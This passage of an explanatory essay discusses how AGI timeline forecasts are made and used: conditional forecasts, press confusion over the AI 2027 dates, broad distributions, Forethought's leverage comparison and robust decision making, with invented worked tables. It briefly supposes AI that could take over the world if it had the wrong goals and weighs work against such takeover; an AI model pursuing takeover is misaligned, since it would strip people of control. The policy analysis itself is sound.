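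The authors consider the conditional forecast more informative than one that tries to weigh every possible degree of slowdown. It is certainly more useful to a government deciding whether to regulate, because the government needs to know what would happen if it did nothing, and an unconditional forecast already includes a guess about what it will do. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a probability alone does not show how their choices would change it. They recommend asking how the dates would change under different policies.

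Forecasters may also influence those policies. Eleven days before the August update, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating the pace of AI development in the United States, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. If a forecast of early AGI persuades legislators to slow development, forecasters have to allow for that effect in an unconditional forecast but not in a conditional one.

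The reader no longer gets the probability that the milestone will actually be reached. She has to account for the chance of a slowdown herself, which is harder than it looks because governments are more likely to intervene if progress is fast. Suppose fast and slow technical progress are equally likely, and a slowdown always prevents the milestone by 2030.

| Technical progress | Chance of a slowdown | Milestone by 2030 if nobody slows AI down | Milestone by 2030 overall |
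|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Slow | 10% | 30% | 27% |
| Average | 30% | 60% | 36% |

Multiplying the conditional forecast of 60 percent by the 70 percent chance of no slowdown gives 42 percent. The correct answer is 36 percent, because the futures without a slowdown are mostly those in which progress was slow anyway. Calculating it requires knowing how the risk of a slowdown depends on the pace of progress, which the conditional forecast does not include.

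Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If governments halt AI development in 2028, nobody will find out whether 60 percent was a good forecast for 2030. Shorter interruptions cause arguments, since even a few weeks' pause for safety tests makes development slower than the fastest feasible pace. A forecaster whose milestone comes late could blame the pause, and critics could reasonably reply that it was too short to matter.

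### Most likely years mistaken for medians

In January 2026, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their predictions later. The project objected that the newspapers had compared different kinds of number. They compared 2027, which had been the most likely year for the events in the scenario, with the date the forecasters' latest model gave when every setting was at its median. The Washington Post also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median.

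The forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. But measuring the change from 2027 instead of 2028 overstates it by about a year. Some of the articles also implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027, although their medians at the time were later. Several attributed a date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's settings.

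Comparing a forecast's most likely year with its median can make the forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't. One of Kokotajlo's 2026 distributions for expert-level AI peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030. A journalist who took 2028 from an old article and 2030 from a new one would report a two-year delay. Readers might then conclude that the forecaster had been too optimistic and lower the next probability he gives.

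The project accepted that the comparison was tricky, because it had not displayed its new most likely years or its old medians very prominently. It changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. It also contacted the publications, but only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

Publishing several figures therefore helps only if each is clearly labeled. For example, "a 27 percent chance by the end of 2028 and an even chance by 2030" is harder to misread than "2028" or "2030".

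### Ranges and scenarios

Ord argues for "broad timelines", a probability distribution that covers a wide range of dates, instead of a single year. He thinks well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide distributions themselves. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and he gives it an 80 percent chance of arriving between 3 and 100 years from now.

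He divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms to show what a single year leaves out. The chance that AGI arrives is 28 percent during the current term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. Someone who plans only for the next term, because it is the most likely, ignores 65 percent of the distribution.

A range can also show when a disagreement doesn't matter. The unadjusted version of the invented model and its five adjusted versions gave probabilities from 53 to 72 percent for 2035. Anyone with a *C*/*L* of 0.1 should prepare whichever version is right, and anyone with a *C*/*L* of 0.8 should not prepare under any of them. At 0.6 the decision depends on which version is right, so it is worth spending time choosing between them.

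A wide distribution can hide why people disagree. If one expert gives AGI by 2035 a 60 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, their average is 35 percent. A third expert might also give 35 percent because she is generally unsure. Someone who knows the first two forecasts, and not just their average, can ask what evidence would settle the disagreement.

Scenarios can show how the world would differ depending on when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to identify plausible futures that would have large consequences and for which people are not adequately prepared. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares futures in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably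 reaches that point first, and the world looks much as it does now. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been part of the economy.

Forethought argues that the choice of which of these futures to work on depends on both the probability of each future and its leverage, meaning how much good a person's work would do if that future came about. In its note, Forethought compares only the leverage. The researchers estimate that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, largely because a very fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely.

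Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points if AGI arrives in 2027 or by 1 point if it arrives in 2035, and the future is worth 1 on the 2027 timeline and 1.4 on the 2035 timeline. Her leverage, the risk reduction multiplied by the value of the future, is 2 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2035. If she gives the timelines probabilities of 30 and 35 percent, weighting leverage by probability gives 0.60 and 0.49, so she should work on the 2027 timeline. A conservative adjustment that cuts its probability from 30 to 20 percent reduces 0.60 to 0.40, so she should work on the 2035 timeline instead.

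The answer also depends on the person and the problem. Forethought thinks efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away, with research most valuable at the early end and funding at the late end. For efforts to improve the future in other ways, it favours timelines of more than 10 years. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced mix, which leaves open how much to spend on each timeline.

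### Plans that work under many models

Robust decision making starts from the plans instead of the forecast. It grew partly out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about combat simulations. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight rather than predictions. The sceptics asked what use insight was from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

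The method uses models to test plans. Analysts and decision-makers first agree on their aims, the available plans and the main uncertainties. They run each plan through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, then revise it and test it again. They want a plan that does well compared with the alternatives in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them. Such a plan usually includes developments to watch for, called signposts, and actions to take if they appear.

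A small invented example shows the idea. The numbers are total costs, including any damage.

| Plan | AGI before 2030 | AGI from 2030 to 2049 | No AGI before 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 60 | 0 | 70 |
| Start small and expand at signposts | 50 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Full programme now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for that future. For example, waiting costs 70 more than the full programme if AGI comes before 2030. Starting small has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest average cost with or without the fallback, so people who disagree about the adjustment can still agree on the plan. Using the invented model's output, starting small costs 27 on average, compared with 30 for the full programme and 69 for waiting. With the fallback, the averages are 23, 30 and 55.

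Minimising the largest regret and minimising the average cost might favour different choices if the costs were different. If starting small cost 65 in the first future instead of 50, its largest regret would be 35, which is more than the full programme's. But on the adjusted forecast, starting small would still be cheaper on average, at 26 compared with 30. Minimising the largest regret ignores how likely each future is, so one bad result can determine the choice even if it is unlikely. It also requires choosing which futures to include, and leaving one out because it seems far-fetched is itself a judgement about probability.

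The advice of Sarma and colleagues has some of the same weaknesses. They recommend measures that would be valuable whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, better tests of AI systems and international forums. But they admit that some of the beliefs they combine contradict each other, and that their research priorities cannot all be important at once. If AGI comes very soon, most of that research would be too late to matter. A government that can't afford everything they recommend therefore still has to estimate how likely AGI is to come very soon.

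Signposts help postpone the decision until there is more evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying a fixed response to each signpost. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone of this kind led to a dramatic change in policy.
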